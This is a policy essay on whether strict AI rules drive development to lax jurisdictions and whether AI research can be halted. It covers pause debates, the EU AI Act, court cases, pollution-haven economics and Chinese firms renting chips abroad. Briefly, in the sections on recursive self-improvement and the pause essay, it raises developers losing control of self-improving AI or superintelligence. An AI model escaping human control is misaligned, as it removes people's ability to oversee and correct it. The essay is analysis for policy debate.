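# Would strict AI regulation create havens for bad actors, and can AI research be stopped?

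## The two claims and where they come from

A government that considers strict rules for artificial intelligence (AI) will hear two objections. One is that development will move to places without such rules, where hostile or reckless people will gain the advantage. The other is that nobody can stop AI research, so a country that holds back only changes who makes the advances first. Both objections are older than any AI system now in use, and both returned in September 2026. Dario Amodei (2026), head of the leading US developer Anthropic, asked AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. The heads of its rivals OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. President Donald Trump rejected it, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely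 to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, found China's leader, Xi Jinping, no more willing to slow down.

### What it takes to build a model

The AI models in dispute consist mostly of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. During training, a computer repeatedly runs the model on vast amounts of text and other data, measures the errors in its predictions, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them. Developers then refine the model for particular kinds of work. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that a growing share of recent progress comes from this refinement and from letting models use more computing power on each answer.

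Training and running an AI model both use computing power (compute), which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at a given time, takes so much compute that AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of data centre investment, according to Bengio and colleagues. Running a finished model for one user takes comparatively little. Most proposals to stop AI development cover only training, so people could keep using existing models.

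Anyone with a copy of an AI model's weights can run the model without the original developer's permission or safeguards. Some companies publish their weights, and once people have downloaded such an open-weight model, nobody can recall it. Keeping the weights secret helps, but a rival can still ask a model a great many questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique known as distillation. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of doing this to American models on an "aggressive, malicious" scale. China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless and distillation a common practice, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026).

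The last of the basic ideas is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their more capable successors. The mathematician I. J. Good described it in the 1960s, and Amodei writes that since roughly the summer of 2026 it has been the main reason for much faster progress. It raises the stakes of both objections, because a developer whose AI speeds up its own research might turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody can close, and might also lose control of what it has built.

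### The haven claim, step by step

A regulatory haven is a jurisdiction whose weak rules or weak enforcement attract activity that other places restrict. Set out as premises, the claim about havens runs like this:

1. Strict rules raise the cost of building AI in the country that adopts them.
2. Developers move to a country with weaker rules, or developers already there overtake them.
3. The people who lead as a result are less careful than the ones they replaced, or hostile.
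4. What they gain endangers the careful country.
5. So strict rules leave the careful country less safe than it would have been without them.

Premise 2 combines relocation, in which a company or its staff leave the country, with overtaking, in which rivals abroad keep going while developers at home slow down. The word "haven" suggests relocation, but American politicians who warn about China nearly always mean overtaking. Overtaking could happen even if a country's capital and chips kept every developer from leaving.

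Premise 3 doesn't specify who the bad actors are. The term covers any state, group or person who would use or build AI in ways that seriously harm others. That includes a hostile government training its own frontier model and a criminal gang renting access to a model from a company that doesn't vet its customers. The government gains from being ahead in AI, while the gang only needs a model good enough for fraud or hacking, so evidence about one is of little use for judging the other.

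The conclusion also requires that the danger from abroad be larger than the harm the rules prevent at home, so a person could grant the first four premises and still favour the rules.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), law professor Gilad Abiri argues against a similar view, that a nation must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He rejects three assumptions behind it: that a lead in AI lasts, that rules slow innovation, and that speed without safeguards makes a nation safer. Against the first, he cites the performance gap between US and Chinese systems, which fell from nine percent to two in thirteen months. If rivals catch up within months, a country gains little lasting advantage by dropping its rules, but a country only months ahead also loses its lead quickly once it slows down. Which of these matters more depends on how valuable the lead is.

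People can accept part of the haven claim and still want to slow AI. Amodei wants slower development but also thinks a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world, which is premises 3 and 4 applied to China. He therefore wants Washington to keep denying China the most advanced chips. He disagrees with Trump about premise 2, whether slowing down has to mean falling behind.

### Three versions of "it cannot be stopped"

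People who say that nobody can stop AI research may mean any of three things, and what would refute one leaves the others standing.

People who say AI research can't be stopped may mean that the knowledge can't be erased. Thousands of people know how to train a model, and the papers and code are stored on computers all over the world. This is true, but it does little to support their claim, because a team that has read every paper still needs the compute to train a model.

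People who say AI research can't be stopped may mean that no authority reaches every developer. Some will work in countries outside any agreement, and others will hide. Whether this would defeat a ban depends on what it takes to build a dangerous model. If a few people with ordinary computers can do it, inspectors won't find them all, but a warehouse of scarce chips is much harder to hide.

Or they may mean that the rewards are so large that no one would be willing to abstain, even if inspectors could find everybody. An online essay, *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, makes a recent version of this argument. It considers a country that has agreed to pause and cannot tell whether its rival is secretly cheating. If the country keeps its word and the rival reaches superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), the country becomes permanently subordinate. If the country cheats and the rival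 catches it, the country suffers sanctions or perhaps strikes, which are bad but limited. The essay argues that a planner who wants to minimize the worst possible regret will therefore cheat, "regardless of how dangerous they think superintelligence might be".

A commenter on the essay pointed out a weakness in the calculation, which assumes that whoever wins gets to enjoy the prize. If nobody yet knows how to control such a system, the cheater loses along with everyone else and has no reason to cheat first. The author conceded that the prize would then be a gamble, but held that checking on the rival would still be a problem. The commenter replied that advanced chip factories and giant data centres are hard to miss. The author answered that the danger depends on capability, not compute, and that better methods might reach the same capability with less compute. This is a good point, since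 algorithmic efficiency (how much capability a given amount of compute yields) does keep rising. But the author's concession weakens the argument more than this point strengthens it, because a government has reason to cheat only if it believes it could control what it built, and that belief can change.

### Where the claims come from

Both claims appear in Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a talk given at a symposium sponsored by NASA. Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic, military and even artistic advantage that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also argued that progress would continue even if all the world's governments understood the threat and were "in deadly fear of it". He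 based both claims on competitive advantage, which supports the first much better than the second. A single country that abstains does give others the advantage, but if every government were in deadly fear of the technology, they might no longer see it as an advantage.

Seven years later Bill Joy (2000), a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* that humanity give up research into the most dangerous parts of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (including intelligent machines). He called this relinquishment. Joy accepted that ideas "can't be put back in a box" and, unlike uranium, don't need to be mined. He took this as a reason to act before the ideas got out.

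His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which the United States took alone and without preconditions. The reasoning was that such weapons take enormous effort to create but very little to copy, so a country that develops them ends up arming its enemies. The same worry now applies to AI models, because people can steal or download their weights and rivals can distil their abilities. If bad actors get their tools from the careful country's own research, that reverses the haven claim, and premise 4 counts against continuing the research as well as against stopping it.

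Joy expected enforcement to be difficult. Nuclear work had split fairly cleanly into civilian and military, and test explosions were easy to detect. The new technologies were thoroughly commercial, so verifying compliance would require inspections on an unprecedented scale, which would intrude on privacy and threaten trade secrets. He also wanted scientists to take an oath like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it.

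The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) replied to Joy that October in *Promise and Peril*. His own forecasts had helped to alarm Joy, and he agreed that the dangers were real. But he argued that abandoning whole fields would drive them underground, where "less stable, less responsible practitioners", such as terrorists, would have the deadly expertise to themselves. In his account, the haven forms because a ban removes the people who obey it, not because research moves to another country. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* similarly argues that a pause on AI would leave the field to whoever is reckless enough to cheat.

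Kurzweil also thought that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide". He did accept "fine-grained" relinquishment, a ban on particular designs such as nanomachines that can copy themselves in the wild. He said himself that he and Joy disagreed over how much to give up.

The fullest early statement about AI in particular came from law professor John McGinnis in *Accelerating AI* (2010). He held that governments could not regulate AI research "without empowering the worst nations on earth". If the United States gave up AI, he argued, rogue states would have more reason to build it. A worldwide agreement would face the obstacles that have defeated nuclear disarmament, and worse ones, because a bomb needs heavy infrastructure whereas people can do AI research "in a garage". Even a ban on a nation's own residents would be hard to enforce. He also argued that many scientists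 would refuse Joy's oath, that governments would not let others keep it, that industry would pay them to break it, and that nobody can predict which discoveries will advance AI. McGinnis wanted public money for research into safe AI, hoping that safe systems would get a head start and help contain the rest.

McGinnis limited these claims to the technology of the time, which has since changed. Some research, including work on better methods, can still be done in a garage, but training a frontier model no longer can. His argument that no authority can reach every developer is therefore weaker than it was in 2010, at least for the most capable systems. His argument from the rewards is stronger, because far more money and military interest are now involved.

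### Where the claims pull apart

McGinnis used both claims, as many people do, but they are hard to reconcile. The haven claim assumes that rules constrain developers, since rules they could ignore would drive nobody away. The claim that AI cannot be stopped, in its strongest form, assumes that rules don't constrain them. If governments can control compute, they can close a haven by using export controls (rules on which goods and services may go abroad) to deny it compute. If they can control nothing, domestic rules affect only who builds AI, not whether it gets built.

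Kurzweil offers the one consistent way to hold both claims, which is that the law restrains careful researchers but not reckless ones. This works only if reckless researchers can do without whatever governments can control.

How the claims apply also depends heavily on the proposal. Regulation lets AI development continue under conditions, while a halt stops work on more capable AI, temporarily or indefinitely. A country can regulate or halt on its own, or jointly with many others, though some holdouts may stay outside a joint agreement.

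| Proposal | What the haven claim adds up to | What "cannot be stopped" adds up to |
|---|---|---|
| One country regulates | All the premises apply, but only as strongly as the rules are costly (premise 1) | Little, since nothing has to stop; some developers may hide |
| One country halts | Overtaking (premise 2) is very likely if rivals are close; the dispute is over premises 3 and 4 | Reach and rewards both count: developers abroad carry on |
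| Many countries regulate | Premise 2 applies only to holdouts with enough compute and skill | Reach counts: every government must enforce, and some may do it laxly |
| Many countries halt | Premises 2 to 4 apply to holdouts and secret projects | All three count fully: people remember how, some can hide, and everyone is tempted |

In much of the public argument, one side attacks the second row while the other defends the fourth. In the satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter keeps proposing a treaty with China, and an opponent keeps replying that America cannot pause alone. The campaign group PauseAI does ask mainly for an international pause under a treaty that China also signs. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, called for an "immediate, indefinite, international moratorium" in The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*. The opponents' worry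 is still fair, because a country aiming for the fourth row could land in the second if others signed and cheated. Krueger's answer is to make each step conditional, so that company heads, then the United States and China, then everyone else, stop only if the others do.

Amodei's proposal falls between the rows because pacing, as he uses the word, slows the growth of capabilities without stopping it. According to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*, he ranks the possible international agreements by difficulty. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Shared testing of models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still.

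Any of these needs China's cooperation, but restricting access to compute, the remedy for havens, gets in the way of a treaty. Lizzi Lee, who studies China at the Asia Society Policy Institute, described Beijing's side to the Los Angeles Times: if Washington wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting its access to compute, what would that cooperation look like?

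## Whether strict rules make AI developers leave

Relocation can make a strict country less safe only if its rules push a developer, or a significant part of one, into another country. But some parts of an AI company can relocate much faster than others, and most laws cover only part of the company.

| What could move | How easily | What the company escapes |
|---|---|---|
| A training run | In days or weeks, if the company can rent enough chips abroad | Rules on how developers may train models |
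| The legal seat | In months, with paperwork and often a tax bill | Rules on locally registered companies |
| Staff | Slowly; people need visas, and many won't go | Rules on what residents may work on |
| Data centres | Barely; a company can ship the chips, but replacing the buildings and power supply takes years | Rules on operating large computers |
| Customers | Not at all; the company can only give them up | Rules on what anyone may sell or use in the country |

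Large developers already keep their offices and training sites in different places, for reasons that have little to do with regulation. OpenAI has its head office in San Francisco and trains models in Abilene, Texas. Elon Musk's xAI built its main training site in Memphis, Tennessee. Both companies chose places where they could get land and electricity quickly. A California law that covered only training within the state would not apply to either site, so neither company would have to move to avoid it.

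### What a law can reach

A British court case shows how easily a company can fall outside a rule on training. Stability AI, a London company, trained its image generator Stable Diffusion on millions of pictures from the internet, many of them from the photo agency Getty Images, and Getty sued in the High Court. British copyright law covers only copying that happens in the UK. According to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*, Stability never denied copying the pictures, only doing so in Britain.

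Some of Stability's staff and contractors worked in the UK, so Getty had reason to think some of the copying happened there too. But the training process was complicated and Stability kept limited records of it. At trial its witnesses testified, fairly convincingly, that all the training ran on cloud servers outside the country and that nobody had needed to download the training data to British machines. Getty dropped the claim. It admitted it had no evidence of training in the UK, as Tobitt (2025) reported in the trade paper Press Gazette.

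Getty still argued that offering the finished model, Stable Diffusion, to British users amounted to importing unlawful copies, according to Castanet's *Stability AI largely wins UK court battle against Getty Images*. Justice Joanna Smith rejected this in November 2025 because the model doesn't store or reproduce the pictures. She later gave Getty permission to appeal, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* says the case will go to the Court of Appeal in 2026. If the appeal fails, a company can train abroad and British copyright law won't apply, as the University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) describes.

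Stability got this result without relocating. Its headquarters and part of its staff were in Britain throughout. Renting servers in another country is an ordinary way to train a model, so a developer can end up outside a national rule on training without planning to.

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies based on where AI is sold or used rather than where it is trained. According to *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025), it covers AI systems and general-purpose models that a company sells or puts into service in the EU, systems whose outputs people use there, and organisations based there that deploy AI. Providers from outside the EU have to appoint a representative inside it. The largest fines, which are for banned practices, reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue. One of the act's recitals (the explanatory notes at the front)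 also covers the problem that defeated Getty, stating that anyone selling a general-purpose model in the EU should respect EU copyright law wherever the training took place.

A developer that wants European customers gains nothing under the EU AI Act by basing its engineers elsewhere, whether it is an American company keeping them out of Europe or a French one moving them to Dubai. The only way to avoid the act is to give up a market of about 450 million people.

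This protection doesn't cover models that never become products, and that is where the haven claim is strongest. The AI Act excludes systems built solely for military or national security purposes, and it mostly excludes models that a company uses only for its own internal work. These exclusions hardly matter if the worry is that a chatbot will mistreat European consumers. But the place of training matters a great deal if someone might build a dangerous system and use it, or lose control of it. The risk of losing European customers doesn't restrain a hostile government's weapons programme, because it has none.

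A halt is therefore easier to escape by relocating than ordinary regulation is, because it has to restrict training, which is the easiest thing on the list to move. A country that halted alone could use the copyright recital's method and refuse to admit any model trained in breach of its halt, wherever the training happened. That would give companies that wanted to sell there a reason to comply, but it wouldn't give governments or criminals one.

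Companies can also stay in a market and change what they do so that less of the law applies. Yew and colleagues call this "avoision", conduct between legal avoidance and illegal evasion. A firm might have a human sign off on a system's recommendations, then argue that the system is no longer autonomous enough to count as AI under the act. Yew and colleagues cite precedents from other industries. When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to cause mutations instead, which gave them similar crops that the rules didn't cover. Chrysler designed its 2001 mini-cruiser so that American environmental regulators would class it as a light truck, which faced easier standards than a car. The researchers found little documentation of companies doing this to the AI Act so far, and most of the tactics they list are informed guesses. But avoision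 is cheaper than leaving, and I expect regulators to see much more of it than of companies moving away.

### How governments and companies bargain

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, two legal scholars and a computer scientist, analyse these choices as a game. A government decides whether to regulate AI. If it does, companies comply or evade the rules. If they evade, the government either tolerates the evasion or steps up enforcement, for instance by applying its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home. Companies can also leave the market if complying or evading becomes too costly. A country may therefore end up with no rules, compliance, partial evasion or companies leaving. Compliance is most likely when evading costs more than obeying, or when companies fear that evasion will bring harsher rules later.

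In this game, a company that withdraws gives up customers. The paper's examples are Google and Meta, which pulled out of China rather than obey its censorship laws, and companies that have held products back from Europe. Neither Google nor Meta moved its research to a more lenient country as a result.

Regulation works differently when many governments regulate at once, because they compete for investment and companies can play them off against each other. A powerful market may set the standard for everyone, which is called the Brussels effect. For example, Apple switched its chargers to USB-C worldwide after the EU required it. Governments may harmonise their rules, tolerate one another's differences, or insist on separate regimes regardless of the consequences. Lancieri and colleagues expect "strategic fragmentation", in which countries set their own rules on matters such as compute and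 training data and cooperate selectively elsewhere. The model is stylised and contains no estimates, so it can't be used to estimate how many companies a given rule would drive away.

Lancieri and colleagues treat President Trump's January 2025 order, which rescinded several of his predecessor's AI safety measures, as a possible invitation to companies to shift operations to the United States. For a European regulator, then, the most likely haven is an ally with courts, a free press and most of the world's leading AI developers. A European company's move to California may be a loss to Europe's economy, but it doesn't put AI in the hands of a bad actor, so premise 3 of the haven claim fails in that case.

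They worry more that companies will capture regulators. They say that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator and so blocked enforcement of the EU's data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and that the French developer Mistral partly succeeded in shaping the EU's AI rules to suit its own interests. Moving between EU countries is far easier than leaving the EU, so differences in enforcement between member states may matter more than differences between EU law and laws elsewhere. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, sees a similar risk in the act's "sandboxes", schemes in which a national regulator supervises companies while they test new systems. Every member state has to provide one, and governments hope that a good one will attract AI businesses. If national regulators interpret the act differently,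 companies can choose the country whose interpretation suits them best.

### Threats to leave, and what followed

In May 2023, while the EU was still drafting the AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply and would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't. Two days later he said OpenAI had no plans to leave. The company opened an office in Dublin that year, and in July 2025 it signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Meta refused to sign the code, citing legal uncertainty, but kept operating in Europe.

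At the end of March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. The company restored access four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check.

None of this proves that the 2023 threat was empty. OpenAI also lobbied against classing general-purpose systems like its own as high-risk, and the final act didn't class them that way. A threat to leave may change the rule, and then nobody learns whether the company would have left. Counting departures will therefore understate how much the fear of them affects the law.

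California had the same argument a year later over SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models take precautions against catastrophic harm and held them liable if they didn't. OpenAI wrote in August 2024 that it would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. The bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, replied that it applied to any company doing business in California, so developers couldn't avoid it by moving their head offices. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting mainly that it singled out large models regardless of how people used them.

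Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that Anthropic had endorsed. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, protects whistleblowers, and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. Since it took effect in January 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all kept their headquarters in California. This is weak evidence about what SB 1047 would have done, because SB 53 omits the liability provisions that developers most disliked. Leaving would also have gained them little, because New York adopted a similar law in December 2025.

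Companies that dislike a state's AI rules can lobby the federal government to override them, which is easier than moving. The industry pressed Congress to bar states from regulating AI, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Companies and trade groups still predict that strict rules will drive developers away. *Antitrust at a Crossroads*, from the trade group the App Association, predicts that capital and talent will migrate to "more innovation-friendly jurisdictions" if the United States copies Europe's rules on digital markets. OpenAI was more precise in its 2025 submission to the British government on copyright, which Abiri quotes. It said that companies decide where to train models "based on regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost, and ease of compliance". This is believable for training, and the Getty case supports it, but it is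 much weaker evidence of where a company will keep its people. A survey by the industry group Tech Nation, which Abiri also cites, found that 43% of British founders were considering moving their headquarters abroad, but Tech Nation linked this to a shortage of capital and skilled people.

The AI company Manus, which makes software agents, moved its headquarters and core engineers from China to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. American limits on investing in Chinese AI and the difficulty of selling a Chinese product abroad explain the move better than China's demanding AI rules do. China's Commerce Ministry later opened a review of the sale, so moving had not put the company beyond Beijing's reach.

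### How far other industries moved

Economists have spent decades looking for a similar effect in pollution control. The "pollution haven" hypothesis predicts that strict environmental rules push dirty factories into countries with lax ones. Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017) reviewed the studies in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* and found that leading other countries on environmental policy has small but statistically significant adverse effects on trade, jobs, plant location and productivity. These effects are concentrated in the short run and in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy.

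Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, compared 130 American manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986 and found that imports from Canada and Mexico grew most where the cost of pollution control had risen most. For the average industry, those costs accounted for about a tenth of the growth in trade. Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, found that the US Clean Air Act led the multinationals it covered to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. These firms didn't favour developing countries, though we would expect them to if they were looking for lax rules.

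The haven effect exists, but it is modest when a rule adds modestly to a company's costs. That finding does not apply to a ban.

Bitcoin mining shows what can happen with a ban. Miners earn coins by running specialised computers around the clock, so their business, like AI training, consists mostly of chips and electricity. In May and June 2021 China's authorities ordered them to shut down. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research centre that estimates where the world's mining takes place, recorded these shares:

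| Country | April 2021, before the ban | August 2021, just after | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% |

The computing power of the whole network roughly halved within weeks but was back at its old level by about the end of the year, even though China had got rid of more than half of its mining.

The August figure of zero is almost certainly wrong. Cambridge bases its figures on the internet addresses miners connect through, and its figure for China returned to 22% in September, much faster than anyone could have rebuilt the industry. Its researchers concluded that many miners had gone underground, using foreign addresses to hide their location and running small, scattered operations, often on electricity from outside the public grid. This evidence supports both claims against strict regulation, since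 much of the activity moved abroad and some of it never stopped.

AI training should be harder to move than mining, and much harder to hide. Miners could pack their machines into containers and plug them in wherever power was cheap, because they had few employees, no local customers, and computers that didn't need to be near each other. A frontier training run needs many thousands of chips with very fast connections between them, which is why developers build such large sites. But a developer can rent chips abroad without shipping anything, so where spare capacity exists, a single training run could leave faster than the miners did.

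Most of the miners who left went where they could find electricity, capital and reliable property rights. The United States gained the most. Kazakhstan also gained miners quickly, but it ran short of power and began cutting them off within months. An industry that needs vast amounts of equipment has good reasons to avoid the most lawless places.

### Whether rules slow the developers who stay

A country could keep all its developers and still fall behind if its rules held them back. The most often cited estimates of the AI Act's cost, which Yew and colleagues repeat, are up to €400,000 to bring a system into compliance and up to 17% added to development costs. Both come from a 2021 study for the European Commission. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the act, treated such figures as an overhead on all AI spending. The Centre for European Policy Studies, which had worked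 on the original study, objected that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, and only to companies that had none of the required practices in place.

Neither number was meant for frontier models, since legislators added the obligations for general-purpose models later. A cost of €400,000 could decide whether a small company can offer software that screens job applicants, but it is less than 1% of the roughly $100 million that Abiri estimates it costs to train a leading American model.

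Abiri goes further and argues that good regulation often speeds companies up. The evidence for this is uneven. IBM reports that adopting common standards for tracing data cut the time it spent clearing third-party data by 58%, but IBM was assessing its own programme. Companies that completed testing in the British financial regulator's sandbox got 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but the regulator chose which companies got in, and Ahern notes that there is little research on whether sandboxes work. Abiri also presents a survey as early data on AI regulation, in which 57% of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main catalyst for growth, but that figure was about the market in digital assets.

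The environmental evidence is also less favourable than Abiri suggests. Abiri cites Dechezleprêtre and Sato, who did find that regulation induces innovation in clean technology, but they added that the benefits don't appear large enough to outweigh the costs for the regulated companies. Abiri concedes that bad rules can do real damage, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, America's banking reform after the 2008 financial crisis, which raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and burdened small banks most.

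Studies of the GDPR give critics of regulation better evidence than their trade associations' forecasts do. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that the GDPR led about a third of them to disappear and halved the rate at which new ones arrived. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, estimated that it raised the cost of data for European firms by about 20% and that these firms stored 26% less data than comparable American ones. The GDPR, like the AI Act, applies to companies that serve European customers wherever the companies are based, so an app maker couldn't escape it by moving. Such a rule can keep companies from leaving and still hurt local ones more, because a European start-up may have only European customers,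 while a large American company can delay launching in Europe.

The largest tech companies have responded to European rules by delaying releases there. Google released its chatbot Bard in Europe in July 2023, two months after most of the world got it, following questions from the Irish privacy regulator. Apple's AI features reached European iPhones in April 2025, about five months after American ones, and Apple blamed the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Such delays make European users wait for new products, but they don't slow development, because the company keeps training its next model in the meantime.

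Rules that require approval before release can delay a developer's releases at home, and China has had such rules since 2023. Its regulators held back Baidu's chatbot Ernie for roughly six months while they completed a security assessment, according to Abiri. Once the paperwork was standard, most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks. Chinese developers narrowed the gap with American ones while working under stricter release rules than any American developer faced, although American politicians often describe China as the place that will benefit from Western caution. China's rules are mostly about political content and they restrict public release, so its experience is weak evidence about the effect of a limit on training.

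Europe looks worst when measured by investment. According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, private investors put $109 billion into American AI companies in 2024, $9 billion into Chinese ones and $4.5 billion into British ones. But Europe lagged long before the AI Act took effect. Abiri, following the law professor Anu Bradford, attributes the gap mostly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. Britain is a rough comparison because it kept a version of the GDPR when it left the EU but has no equivalent of the AI Act. It still attracted only about 4% of the American total.

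## What bad actors can gain from a lightly regulated country

If some AI work moves to a country with weak rules, what bad actors could get there that they couldn't get otherwise depends on who they are and how they hope to obtain a capable model.

Criminals mostly want money, and AI can help them write convincing messages and break into computers. Armed groups, such as terrorists and insurgents, want recruits and plans for attacks, and the worst fear is that AI will help them make biological weapons. Hostile states want AI for their armies and intelligence services, and they are the only bad actors who could afford to build a frontier model.

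Bad actors can get capable AI by training a frontier model, by downloading an open-weight model and running it on their own or rented computers, or by using a hosted model, which runs on its developer's computers and which people use over the internet. The developer of a hosted model can monitor requests and cut users off, so a customer it would refuse has to go through a reseller or a proxy server, which relays requests and hides where they come from. The table lists what a lightly regulated country would add in each case.

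| | Training a frontier model | Running an open-weight model | Reaching a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | Nothing; no gang has the money or the engineers | Little, beyond a landlord who rents out servers and ignores the police | A reseller who asks no questions |
| Armed groups | Nothing, unless a friendly government builds the model for them | Almost nothing; they can use a computer anywhere | A reseller who asks no questions, though the developer may still see the requests |
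| Hostile states | Chips, if other countries refuse to sell them any | Very little; they can run the model at home | An address abroad that hides who is asking |

The middle column holds so little because people can download open weights in Paris as easily as in a failed state. Gangs do benefit from a lax country when they rent servers there from companies that ignore complaints, as criminals have long done. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on one such company, the Russian firm Zservers, for serving the ransomware gang LockBit. These servers can also run AI models, but strict AI rules didn't create the business, which is older than any AI law.

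A lenient country can also help bad actors by letting its developers release models for anyone to download. Most of China's leading AI companies do this with their best models, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, and the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. If the United States banned open weights, a gang in Ohio would download a Chinese model instead, without having to move to China and even if China were strict about everything else.

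### Offshore AI

In *Offshore* (2023), Brian Nussbaum, a security scholar at the University at Albany and a former intelligence analyst, argued that AI would follow the same path as finance. Rich people hide money by spreading its ownership over so many places that no government can see all of it or seize it. He expected AI companies to do the same once rules began to constrain them.

In one hypothetical case, a firm wants to swing an election in a neighbouring country using a text-writing model with no safeguards. Its own government forbids this, so a holding company in Bermuda runs the model, which it licenses from an Irish firm. The training data comes from a country with weak privacy law, the data centre is in Brazil, and the profits go to a shell company in Guernsey.

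Nussbaum also compared AI to shipping. Owners register a large share of the world's big ships in small countries such as Panama and Liberia, under "flags of convenience", to avoid stricter rules on safety, tax and working conditions. He reasoned that if owners can do this with ships, which are big and easy to track, governments will find software even harder to regulate. He suggested making technology companies vet their customers, as banks must, but warned that this might not work very well.

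ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, made a deal much like his example. It arranged to use 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, which American rules kept Nvidia from selling in China. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, Aolani Cloud, a firm with a holding structure in the Cayman Islands, would own the chips and run them in Malaysia. The deal was legal at the time, and Nvidia had no objection.

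Nussbaum was right about the paperwork, even for training that needs a great deal of compute. The comparison with money works less well for the chips. A bank balance can move from Jersey to Panama in a second, but ByteDance's chips cost about $2.5 billion, were designed by one American company, Nvidia, and have to sit in a building with a very large power supply. Aolani could change its registration in an afternoon, but it would have to go back to Nvidia to replace the chips.

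Ships registered in lightly regulated countries still have to dock elsewhere. Since the 1980s, port authorities in Europe and other regions have inspected foreign ships and detained unsafe ones, whatever flag they fly. The EU's AI Act similarly covers foreign AI products sold in the EU, but a model that a government trains for its own army never enters a market where foreign regulators could check it.

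For small models, Nussbaum's conclusion holds up better than his argument for it. He predicted that models would shrink and spread to less careful people, and they have. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* that by 2025 the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. The election firm he describes could now run a good text-writing model on a computer in its own office instead of going to Ireland or Brazil, though it might still use Guernsey to hide who paid.

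### Chinese developers and American chips

The clearest real case of a haven involves a rival state's AI industry. Since October 2022 the United States has barred the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China. Until November 2026 the controls mostly covered where the chips went and did little to restrict remote use, so a Chinese company that couldn't buy the chips could rent them. Renting was legal even in data centres inside the United States, as Tan (2026) explains in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, but Chinese firms seem to have preferred other countries, where the US government has less power to monitor them.

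INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia. Tencent struck a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips. Tan also counts at least eleven entities linked to the Chinese state that tried to get restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries. Chinese engineers carried hard drives full of training data into Malaysia, according to CSIS's *Beyond the Matrix*.

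The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that data centres abroad would supply about 24% of China's compute by the end of 2026, with three quarters of those data centres in Southeast Asia, according to iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026). *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates about a fifth. Because the rented chips sit in bigger clusters than China's own, it puts their share of the compute that can train frontier models at a third, or roughly the computing power of 1.2 million Nvidia H100 chips. ChinaTalk calls its figures illustrative, and cloud companies rarely reveal who their customers are.

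Malaysia is a haven, but not quite the kind that opponents of AI regulation describe. Chinese developers went there because a foreign government had cut off their supply of chips, not to escape strict rules at home. Malaysia had the chips, along with cheap electricity and good undersea cables. Most of the renters are ordinary companies that train commercial models. They count as bad actors only to the extent that China's army and security services benefit from their work, which is what the US government fears.

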